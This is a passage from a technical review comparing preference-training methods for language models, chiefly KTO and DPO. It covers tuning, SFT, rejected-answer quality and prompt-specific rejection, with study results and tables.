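The variant with DPO's curve is more informative about binary labels. It used the same labels and answers as ordinary KTO and changed only the shape of the loss, yet it lost 11 of the 13.5 points. KTO's advantage on GSM8K therefore seems to come from how its loss levels off, and the binary format contributes little. (The variant is close to BCO without the reward shift, since both apply a cross-entropy loss to each answer separately.)

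Hyperparameter settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Ethayarajh and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 0.5 and the weight on desirable examples from 0.5 to 2, KTO's score ranged from 43.0 to 54.0 on GSM8K and from 30.5 to 52.6 on BBH. They report DPO at only one setting on these benchmarks, having found that a β of 0.1 usually worked best.

### Removing desirable examples

KTO might still benefit from paired data after the pairs are split, because each undesirable answer has a better counterpart elsewhere in the dataset. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing shares of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B. When they discarded 90%, most undesirable answers had no counterpart, and there was one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones. They raised the weight on desirable examples to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO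 trained on the full dataset.

This is good evidence that KTO doesn't depend on hidden pairs. It is less clear that the discarded answers carried useful information, since Llama-7B is in the size range where preference training hardly improved on SFT.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on desirable examples alone, and it performed much like supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same answers. KTO averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for SFT.

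### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

KTO was the only method in these experiments that did not need SFT. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama models trained with KTO directly after pretraining were competitive with those that had SFT first. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations with the user. KTO without SFT kept the average length roughly the same.

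Later results from Ethayarajh and colleagues are more mixed. Llama-3 8B scored 57.9 on GSM8K without SFT and 60.2 with it, while its BBH scores were almost identical. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, scored 20.4 on BBH with KTO alone and 32.4 with another round of SFT before KTO. The two Qwen runs also used different values of β, so SFT may not account for the whole gap.

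Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that running SFT before KTO helped much more on unfamiliar material than on the kind used in training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. A judge model then compared its summaries of Reddit posts and news articles with reference summaries. With KTO alone, the win rate was 79% on Reddit and 41% on news. With SFT on Reddit summaries first, it was 81% on Reddit and 51% on news.

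SFT before preference training doesn't need much data. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of SFT data used before eight kinds of preference training. With 5% to 10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset.

The same study also tested ORPO, which Hong and colleagues designed to combine SFT and preference training in one stage. Trained that way, it had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a measure that corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Running SFT first and then using only the preference part of the loss raised the win rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

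### BCO's less favourable results for KTO

Jung and colleagues compared DPO, KTO and BCO on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. On Anthropic's HH data, KTO improved the win rate over SFT by about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy, which is BCO without its corrections, also performed worse than DPO. Adding the reward shift closed most of the gap, and the result beat DPO on two of the four model-dataset combinations.

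All the methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate five times as high for KTO, so poor tuning could explain some of KTO's deficit. But it cannot explain the whole difference between the two papers, because Ethayarajh and colleagues also mostly used DPO's default settings for KTO, and KTO did well in their experiments.

Jung and colleagues then tested what happens when users like and dislike answers to different kinds of prompt. They took most of the liked answers from ShareGPT conversations and most of the disliked ones from FLAN, a collection of more conventional language tasks. Only a quarter of the examples came from prompts that had both a liked and a disliked answer. On FLAN prompts, KTO and BCO without prompt weighting both made the model worse than it had been after SFT, while full BCO improved it. Ethayarajh and colleagues'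 rule for weighting labels would not have helped KTO here, because the two labels were equally common overall.

A third test simulated a deployed product. Jung and colleagues took three chat models' answers from UltraFeedback and built one dataset from each model's answers, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. KTO failed to align StableLM on two of the three datasets. Prompt weighting improved BCO on every dataset with both base models.

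Each of the two corrections gave a modest gain on its own. StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5's answers was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the reward shift, 14.8% with prompt weighting and 16.2% with both. These figures come from the team that invented BCO, and a gain of one or two points from a single training run may not replicate.

### A comparison that tunes every method

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight losses separately, normally trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. The full study took about 651 GPU-days. *Pairwise* losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. *Pointwise* losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) also push each answer's score up or down regardless of the other's. The study used the same preference pairs for all eight losses.

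KTO and BCO are not among them, but APO-Zero is very close to KTO. For one pair, its loss is

−σ( β × d(chosen) ) + σ( β × d(rejected) )

With equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, KTO's two terms add up to the APO-Zero loss plus 1, a constant that has no effect on training. APO-Zero is therefore the same loss as the fixed-reference variant in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. That variant did worse than full KTO on all four benchmarks in the table above.

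Here are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, after training on UltraFeedback. The margins of error are just under 2 points.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, and this also held for Mistral-7B. But APO-Zero trailed DPO by only 1.7 points, and their margins of error overlap. The result is strong evidence that pairwise losses do better as a group, but much weaker evidence that DPO would beat a well-tuned KTO.

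Differences nearly disappeared at other scales. On UltraFeedback, the groups did not clearly differ with Llama 3.2 3B. When the same model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, with APO-Zero highest at 92.6%. In mathematics, where a program can check the answers, the groups differed little on Qwen2.5-7B, but pairwise losses did consistently better on Qwen2.5-14B, where DPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and APO-Zero 30.8%.

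Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this pattern by the capacity of the model. The answers to some prompts score higher on average than the answers to others, regardless of which answer is better. A pairwise loss ignores these differences because it depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A pointwise loss pushes the model to remove them, which uses capacity that the model could have used for pairs it still ranks wrongly. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks neither loss improves the model much. A toy experiment with tiny networks supports this explanation, but whether removing the differences between prompts is good or bad remains an open question.

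### KTO on newer models

Karouzos and colleagues compared DPO with KTO and found that the ranking depended on the task. After SFT on Reddit summaries, DPO won 90% of comparisons on Reddit and 58% on news, while KTO won 81% and 51%. To test safety, they skipped SFT and trained OLMo-3-7B on judgements about cybercrime prompts, then measured the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag. KTO did better here, reaching 74.5% on cybercrime prompts and 76.5% on prompts about violence, compared with 55.2% and 58.1% for DPO.

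They suggest that KTO may have benefited from unpaired labels. But those labels came from the same comparisons DPO used, so KTO had no extra information about which answers were safe. The lack of SFT is another possible reason, since DPO worked so poorly without it in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. The safety score also counts any unflagged answer as a success, even if it is useless.

In another experiment, Karouzos and colleagues ran SFT on safe answers from a stronger teacher model, which brought OLMo's scores to 99.8% and 95.6%. DPO on pairs with the teacher's answers marked as preferred then lowered them to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept both scores above 95%.

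Labels for code are naturally binary because a program either passes its tests or fails. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization (2026)* built pairs for DPO and single labels for KTO from one pool of candidate programs. Across seven scores, the DPO and KTO versions differed by at most 0.012, with KTO ahead on five. Differences of that size are close to the margins of error the paper reports for KTO elsewhere. However, the two methods could not use the pool equally well, because only KTO can learn from a prompt whose candidates all fail.

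### Which comparisons isolate the loss

In the table, differences are in percentage points and a plus sign means that KTO was ahead of DPO.

| Comparison | Model | Data | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, 1.4B to 30B | Three human preference datasets | Mostly DPO's default settings | About level after SFT; KTO ahead on Llama without it |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral-7B | OpenAssistant | Mostly DPO's default settings | +5.2 with GPT-4 as judge; +10.8 with people |
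| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | One DPO setting; several for KTO | +13.5 on GSM8K; −5.3 on TydiQA |
| Jung and colleagues | StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B | Anthropic HH | Same settings for all | KTO made about half of DPO's gain |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | Separate search for each loss | APO-Zero, the closest relative of KTO: −1.7 on ArenaHard |
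| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics pairs | Separate search for each loss | APO-Zero: −2.0 in average accuracy |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | Reddit summaries | No search in the main text | −9 on Reddit; −7 on news |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B without SFT | Safety judgements on cybercrime | No search in the main text | +19 on cybercrime; +18 on violence |
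| *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | Code-writing model | Programs that pass or fail | DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.4 to +1.2 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues best isolate the effect of the loss, because they trained every method on the same pairs from the same starting model and tuned each one separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues also kept the data fixed when they switched to DPO's curve, but they tested only one untuned setting. Jung and colleagues kept the data fixed in their experiment on the HH data, also without tuning. Training KTO on one answer per prompt changes both the loss and the data, as does the code study.

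None of these experiments compares a large set of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a smaller set of preference pairs that costs the same to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for that tradeoff, expecting the larger number of labels to make up for a weaker signal.

### Learning rate and β

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. If KTO needs a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, an experiment with equal rates puts KTO at a disadvantage. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) still used the same rate for both methods, 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a hundredth of the recommended starting rate for KTO.

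The rule that KTO works best at a higher learning rate than DPO may not hold everywhere. APO-Zero is closely related to KTO, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches on the Llama models it always did best at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO did best at 7 × 10⁻⁷ or 1 × 10⁻⁶. However, the searches only covered rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the best β also differed between the methods.

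The searches also cast doubt on the DPO baseline in Ethayarajh and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in nearly the same way, with SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. DPO worked best with a β of 0.005, compared with the 0.1 used in the earlier experiment. Every pairwise method, including DPO, raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate from under 4% to more than 18%. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiment, DPO raised it only from 6.4% to 7.8%, while KTO reached 12.5%. The evaluations were not identical, but a β of 0.1 probably kept the DPO model too close to its starting point. KTO might also have gained from a wider search.

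Tuning can matter far more than the choice of loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added an adjustable β to ASFT, its win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 points. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization (2026)* calls such tuning unavoidable and often resource-intensive. Searching six values of β and four learning rates takes 24 runs, and adding three ratios of KTO's label weights raises that to 72.

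### Judges and benchmarks

A judge's bias toward long answers can change which of two methods ranks higher. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than ORPO before the correction for length (20.0% to 17.8%), but a lower one after it (23.4% to 24.1%). Both gaps are small compared with their uncertainty, so neither ranking is reliable.

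The judge's instructions can also change which training method scores higher. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions. With a general judge, DPO scored 61.5% after SFT on engineering answers alone and 58.8% after SFT on a mixture of both subjects. When they told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooks, DPO scored 57.6% after SFT on engineering answers alone and 60.9% after SFT on the mixture.

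Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid these biases but still give different rankings. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO scored 87.3% on GSM8K and APO-Zero scored 87.2%. On MATH500, which has harder problems, DPO led by 54.7% to 50.5%. GSM8K had become too easy to show a difference between the methods, although KTO's largest lead in 2024 had been on this benchmark.

### Noisy labels and the amount of data

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO should improve relative to DPO when labels are noisy. The comparisons fit this prediction only loosely. The two methods performed almost equally on code, where tests supply fairly reliable labels, and KTO did better on the human judgements in OpenAssistant. But Jung and colleagues found that DPO did better on Anthropic's HH data, which also records human judgements. These experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of noise. A direct test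 would be to reverse a known share of the labels in one dataset and retune both methods at each noise level.

Such a test would need close attention to β, because β determines how far an answer can be from the reference point before KTO's updates fade. At a β of 0.1, an answer whose d(y) is 100 below the reference point has almost no influence. At 0.003, the best value for APO-Zero on Llama 3.1 8B, the same answer has 98% of the maximum weight. A developer who tunes β for benchmark scores could therefore remove most of KTO's protection against noise without noticing.

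More data does not always help either method much. Karouzos and colleagues used a teacher model to write preferred summaries of news articles, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on either the full set or a tenth of it. Cutting the data to a tenth changed KTO's win rate on news from 83.0% to 84.4%, and DPO's from 78.5% to 77.1%. SFT on the teacher's summaries alone reached 83.4%, so neither method added much to imitation. The teacher wrote in a consistent style that a model could learn from few examples. Learning from users' scattered complaints may well require far more.

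## Experiments that vary the rejected answers

Most comparisons of DPO and KTO keep the answers fixed and change the loss. To find out what the rejected answers contribute, researchers have to keep the loss fixed and change the answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and concluded that DPO's results depend mainly on how good the chosen answers are, and much less on how bad the rejected ones are. In other experiments, though, some kinds of rejected answers helped much more than others.

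### The ratio that determines DPO's optimum

If the two answers in every pair are independent draws, DPO's best policy has the same ratio formula as BCO's. Pan and colleagues prove this. With w for the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and l for that of rejected ones, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × [ w(y) / l(y) ]^(1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one.

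The formula follows from how often each ordering occurs. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, "A chosen, B rejected" appears in proportion to w(A) × l(B), and the reverse in proportion to w(B) × l(A). As with the divided judges earlier, the DPO loss is smallest when the model's odds match these frequencies. That happens for every pair of answers if β × d(y) equals log[w(y)/l(y)] plus a constant, which rearranges to the formula. The argument doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, but independence is a strong assumption because in most datasets a judge picks the better of two answers, so a mediocre answer is chosen when paired with a bad one and rejected when paired with a good one.

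If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is 1, the reference probabilities cancel and the best policy is w. Pan and colleagues argue from this case that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, and that nobody should expect a model to write much better ones. They also point out that two very different sets of rejected answers can lead to similar policies if the sets differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen ones.

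The limit does not hold in general, because the formula depends only on the ratio of w to l. In this invented example, the model already gives good answers more often than they appear in the chosen data.

| Answer | Reference | Chosen (w) | Rejected (l) | w/l | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
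| Poor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

SFT on the chosen answers would lower the share of good answers from 60% towards 40%. DPO's optimum raises it to 77%, or to 88% when β is 0.5, because good answers are twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones.

### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, had a reward model rank them, and ran DPO on different combinations of them. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

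| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
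| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Changing the chosen answers moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected ones moved it by 2.9. On three of the five benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval), scores fell at every step as the rejected answers got better. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend in the effect of the rejected answers, but the effect, though small, looks real on this dataset. A smaller dataset, with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, did not show this pattern.

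Improving the chosen answers also widens the gap between the two halves of a pair, so the table alone can't separate the effect of quality from that of contrast. Pan and colleagues separated them in a further experiment. With the gap at about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, raising the average score of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. When they kept those better answers and swapped in rejected ones that narrowed the gap to 1.9, the score dropped only to 31.6. Across all their comparisons of this kind, raising the chosen answers' average score by one point added 2 to 4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap by one point added less than 1.

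### When DPO turns into SFT

Pan and colleagues analyze a simplified *online DPO* in which the chosen answers stay fixed but the policy writes a new rejected answer for every update. They prove that this method is close to SFT on the chosen answers.

At a small β, every pair has a weight near 0.5, so the update pushes down whatever the policy writes with roughly equal force. These pushes cancel on average. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, pushing A down lowers A's logit by 0.3, and pushing B down raises A's logit by 0.7. The policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average change is −0.21 + 0.21 = 0. This leaves the push on the chosen answers and a weak KL penalty from the next term in the approximation. The proof again assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent. The approximation gets worse as training drives their implicit rewards apart, since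 the weights then move away from 0.5.

In practice, online DPO and SFT on the same chosen answers gave similar results. On UltraFeedback, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, and their scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point.

Ordinary DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones beat this SFT run by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the bad answers seem to have added something that imitation did not. The equivalence with SFT therefore applies to rejected answers that the current policy writes, and we can infer little from it about fixed ones of lower quality.

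### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model might learn from two answers that are both worse than its own, if the contrast between them is informative. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer.

They first removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with even weaker rejected answers, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, and DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

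In a toy experiment that isolates the effect, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three headings preferred to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings and extrapolated far beyond the data, which hardly improved its answers. DPO can overshoot in this way when the two answers in a pair differ in only one respect.

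For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and a smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked which answer was better. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
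| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | (several, including 70B models) | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on Tülu's original data, for which GPT-4o had picked the chosen answers from those of much stronger models. However, Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than Tülu only on average. It scored 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics, where Tülu scored 31.2. The 1.5B model gives clearer evidence on other tests. It scored 66.2 on GSM8K, well below Tülu's 76.0, but DPO on its answers still raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

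Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a single direction. Suppose the chosen answers come from a teacher whose direction has a component of 0.3 along the correct one, and the rejected answers from a teacher with a component of 0.1. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which has a component of +0.2, so the student improves even if its own component is already 0.8. The teachers' errors add noise, but with many dimensions they rarely point in the same direction as the student's errors. If training continued for too long, the student would eventually learn that noise as well. A language model is far more complicated, and its teachers may well share its errors, particularly if they learned from similar data.

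### Whether the two findings conflict

The ratio formula is consistent with both results. In Pan and colleagues' online experiment, the rejected answers come from the model itself, so everything it learns has to come from the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues also tested the opposite case by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model. The chosen answers offered nothing new, so any improvement had to come from the contrast with the rejected ones. The average rose slightly, as predicted, from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2.

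So the rejected answers matter most when the chosen ones are no better than what the model already writes. When the chosen answers are much better, the model can get most of its improvement from imitating them, and making a bad answer worse adds little. The experiments contradict the claim that the chosen answers limit how good the model can become.

Geng and colleagues find that improving the chosen answers beyond the quality of the model's own hardly raises the average benchmark score, while in Pan and colleagues' experiments AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising. The choice of benchmarks explains part of this difference. Moving from the low-quality to the best chosen answers raised AlpacaEval 2 by 10.7 points but GSM8K and IFEval by only about 1 each, so an average over eleven benchmarks would rise much less. Geng and colleagues also report only the best-performing set of rejected answers for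 each source of chosen answers, which leaves out the pairings that worked badly.

### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap widened to about 0.55 and then levelled off. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that widening an already wide gap helps little, although the two groups measured quality on different scales.

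Training on two of the datasets made Tülu worse. Each paired the 72B model's answers with those of another strong model, which had 32 billion parameters in one dataset and 14 billion in the other. The log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answers both fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of answers better than any Tülu could write. So a correctly labeled pair can still harm the model if the rejected answer is too good.

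Developers who select pairs from an existing dataset can measure the gap in two ways. The *explicit margin* is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two answers, and the *implicit margin* is the difference in the policy's own implicit rewards. Earlier work favoured large explicit margins, which indicate a clear preference, or small implicit margins, which indicate that the policy has not yet learned it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the two rules often disagree about the same pair. They combine them:

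alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher, while the policy favored the correct one by 5.5. A plain difference, 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, would rate this pair as extremely valuable. With absolute values it scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than training on pairs selected by either margin alone, for both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. However, this measure also discards pairs in which the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

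### Near misses and plausible errors

A rejected answer can be much worse than the chosen one without containing an obvious mistake. A proof with one false step fails as a proof, but most of its text could belong to a correct one. A model might learn more from such near misses than from gibberish, which it would rarely write anyway.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write mathematical solutions that look convincing but end in a wrong answer. A separate reward model scored how convincing the reasoning was. They then ran DPO on models that had already been through reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The rejected answers were either these convincing wrong solutions or ordinary wrong ones, found by sampling many solutions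 and keeping the failures. The table gives the average of seven benchmarks, recalculated because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible errors worked better than ordinary ones as rejected answers on all three models, and ordinary errors made every model worse. But the gains from plausible errors over the starting models were only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% matches the lead over a model with extra SFT on wrong reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole gain came from a test of school science questions, and the average of the other six benchmarks fell slightly. The experiment is stronger evidence that ordinary errors do harm than that plausible ones help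 much.

DPO raised the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 33.3 to 34.5 when Di and colleagues required the generated rejected solutions to be wrong, but lowered it from 33.3 to 27.0 when they dropped that requirement. A plausible rejected answer therefore has to contain a real error, or training makes the model less likely to produce sound reasoning.

In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) built near misses for ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They altered the correct grid, reversed part of the program that produces it, or had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rule. Across three models and six benchmarks, DPO improved on the SFT starting point by an average of 2.48 points when using the best construction for each model and benchmark. Individual ways of altering grids gave average gains of 1.66 to 2.04 points, and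 random noise, the crudest, did almost as well as changing the shapes of objects. There was no comparison with obviously wrong grids, so these results don't show that the gains came from closeness to the right answer.

The models in this study write several candidate grids and then choose one. A little over half of the extra puzzles solved after DPO came from choosing better among correct and incorrect candidates, and the rest came from writing correct grids more often.

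Near misses also carry a risk that neither study measured. Razin and colleagues found that chosen answers lose the most probability when the model represents them much like the rejected ones, and two solutions that differ in one step are likely to have similar representations.

### Rejected answers from the model itself

Tajwar and colleagues recommended using flawed answers sampled from the model being trained as the rejected answers, and the squeezing effect gives a reason to do this. Pan and colleagues tested the idea by replacing part of their UltraFeedback data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model. With high-quality chosen answers, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% did no better. With low-quality chosen answers, the AlpacaEval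 2 score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7.

The gain of 4.9 points is larger than any Pan and colleagues got by making the rejected answers better or worse. Who wrote a rejected answer may therefore matter more than how bad it is, which fits poorly with their general conclusion that rejected answers have limited importance. But having the policy write more of the rejected answers is not necessarily better. In the online experiment, where it wrote all of them, the score was 37.6.

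On-policy answers are not essential either. Geng and colleagues took both answers in every pair from other models and still matched the results of training on Tülu's own data, and Di and colleagues used a separate generator to produce plausible errors. These studies changed the content of the answers as well as their source, so their results don't show how much on-policy answers would have added.

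### Wrong for one prompt and right for another

A rejected answer can be a good answer to a different prompt. In one example from *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), the prompt is a question, to be answered in Ukrainian, about which country has the world's largest clock. The model replies in Ukrainian that Russia is the largest country by area, which would be a good answer to a question about the largest country.

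DPO's loss depends on the prompt, so in principle a model could learn that a rejected answer is bad only for that prompt. But a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and an ordinary dataset never contains a prompt for which the rejected answer would be right. Wang, Lu and colleagues added such prompts. They started with 1,443 ordinary pairs, each containing a failed answer from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a corrected version by the same model. For 282 of the failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies, and the researchers added the same two answers under that prompt with the preference reversed. They excluded failures that were false, unsafe or incoherent.

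They then checked 146 held-out cases for whether the implicit reward ranked the two answers correctly under each prompt.

| Training data | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicated ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically altered prompts | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Plus 282 pairs with matching new prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

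Ordinary DPO nearly always pushed the model away from a failed answer even on a new prompt where that answer was the better one. The model had learned to avoid the answer largely regardless of the prompt. Faulty labels can't explain this result, because human annotators agreed in 99% of 200 cases that the failed answer was better for the new prompt. The annotators saw only the new prompts and the two answers in random order.

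Implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so the 6.8% does not mean that the model would give the wrong answer 93% of the time. Under the new prompt, the failed answer is the right one. If its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 in log-probability per token, the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, although the model still prefers the right answer. The reversed pairs also had less effect than a reader might infer from the 62.3%. They raised the average margin under the new prompts from −0.349 to 0.011, which is practically zero, so they mostly cancelled the carry-over without teaching a clear preference the other way.

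How far rejection spreads seems to depend on the kind of mistake. When the failed answer had the wrong format or structure, ordinary DPO ranked only 2% of cases correctly under the new prompt. When the failed answer addressed a different question, as in the clock example, it ranked 60% correctly, but there were only ten such cases. In a separate experiment on function calls, where the only error was a wrong argument value, ordinary DPO ranked 76% correctly, and adding reversed pairs raised this to 82%. One possible explanation is that the model learned general preferences about form, such as favouring longer answers, and applied them to every prompt. Ordinary DPO did increase the average answer length on one instruction-following benchmark from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens. When the data included reversed pairs, the average was 2,565.

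The carry-over may also affect what users see. On a test of instructions given over three turns in eight languages, ordinary DPO raised the first-turn score from 85.7 to 87.2 but lowered the third-turn score from 69.5 to 66.1. With reversed pairs, the scores were 87.9 and 70.5. As a control, Wang, Lu and colleagues shuffled the new prompts among the reversed pairs so that they no longer fitted the answers. The third-turn score was 68.3, still higher than with ordinary DPO, so part of the benefit came from having reversed pairs at all.

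Whether a developer should want rejection to spread to other prompts depends on the answer. Instructions for making a poison are bad under almost any prompt, so a model that learned to avoid them only after the exact prompts in the data would be of little use. But an answer with three bullet points is bad only when someone has asked for two. A binary label leaves the same ambiguity, because it marks an answer together with its prompt as undesirable and doesn't indicate which of the two is the reason. A developer using KTO could mark the same answer undesirable under one prompt and desirable under another, but Wang, Lu and colleagues tested only DPO.

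## Training on bad answers alone or marked as bad

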